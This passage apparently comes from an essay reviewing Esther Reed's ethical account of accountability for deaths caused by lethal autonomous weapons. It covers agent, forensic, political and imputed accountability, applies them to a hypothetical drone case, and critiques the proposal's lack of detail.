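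Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, approaches the problem through ethics. Esther Reed, of the University of Exeter, describes three kinds of accountability that can each fail with autonomous weapons:

- **Agent accountability** requires people to answer for what they did or failed to do. It is insufficient when earlier decisions about design have shaped what the weapon does.
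- **Forensic accountability** requires people to explain and justify their conduct to an authority, such as a court. It is unreliable because states carry out weapons reviews so unevenly.
- **Political accountability** is the duty of governments to make the rules and institutions that the other two need. It falters when some of them prefer loose rules.

Reed would therefore add *imputed* accountability, which puts a wrong "on someone's account" even if that person or institution did not commit it directly. In the lorry case, the nine deaths could be imputed to the defence ministry that bought drones tested only in summer, even if no single official there knew enough to be at fault.

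This offers a moral justification for making an institution pay, but it is a poor basis for sending anyone to prison, because a criminal court should punish people for their own guilt. The proposal is also much less developed than war torts. Reed calls for a mechanism but does not specify who would run it, what standard of proof it would use or what it could order, and warns that states will not easily agree to one.
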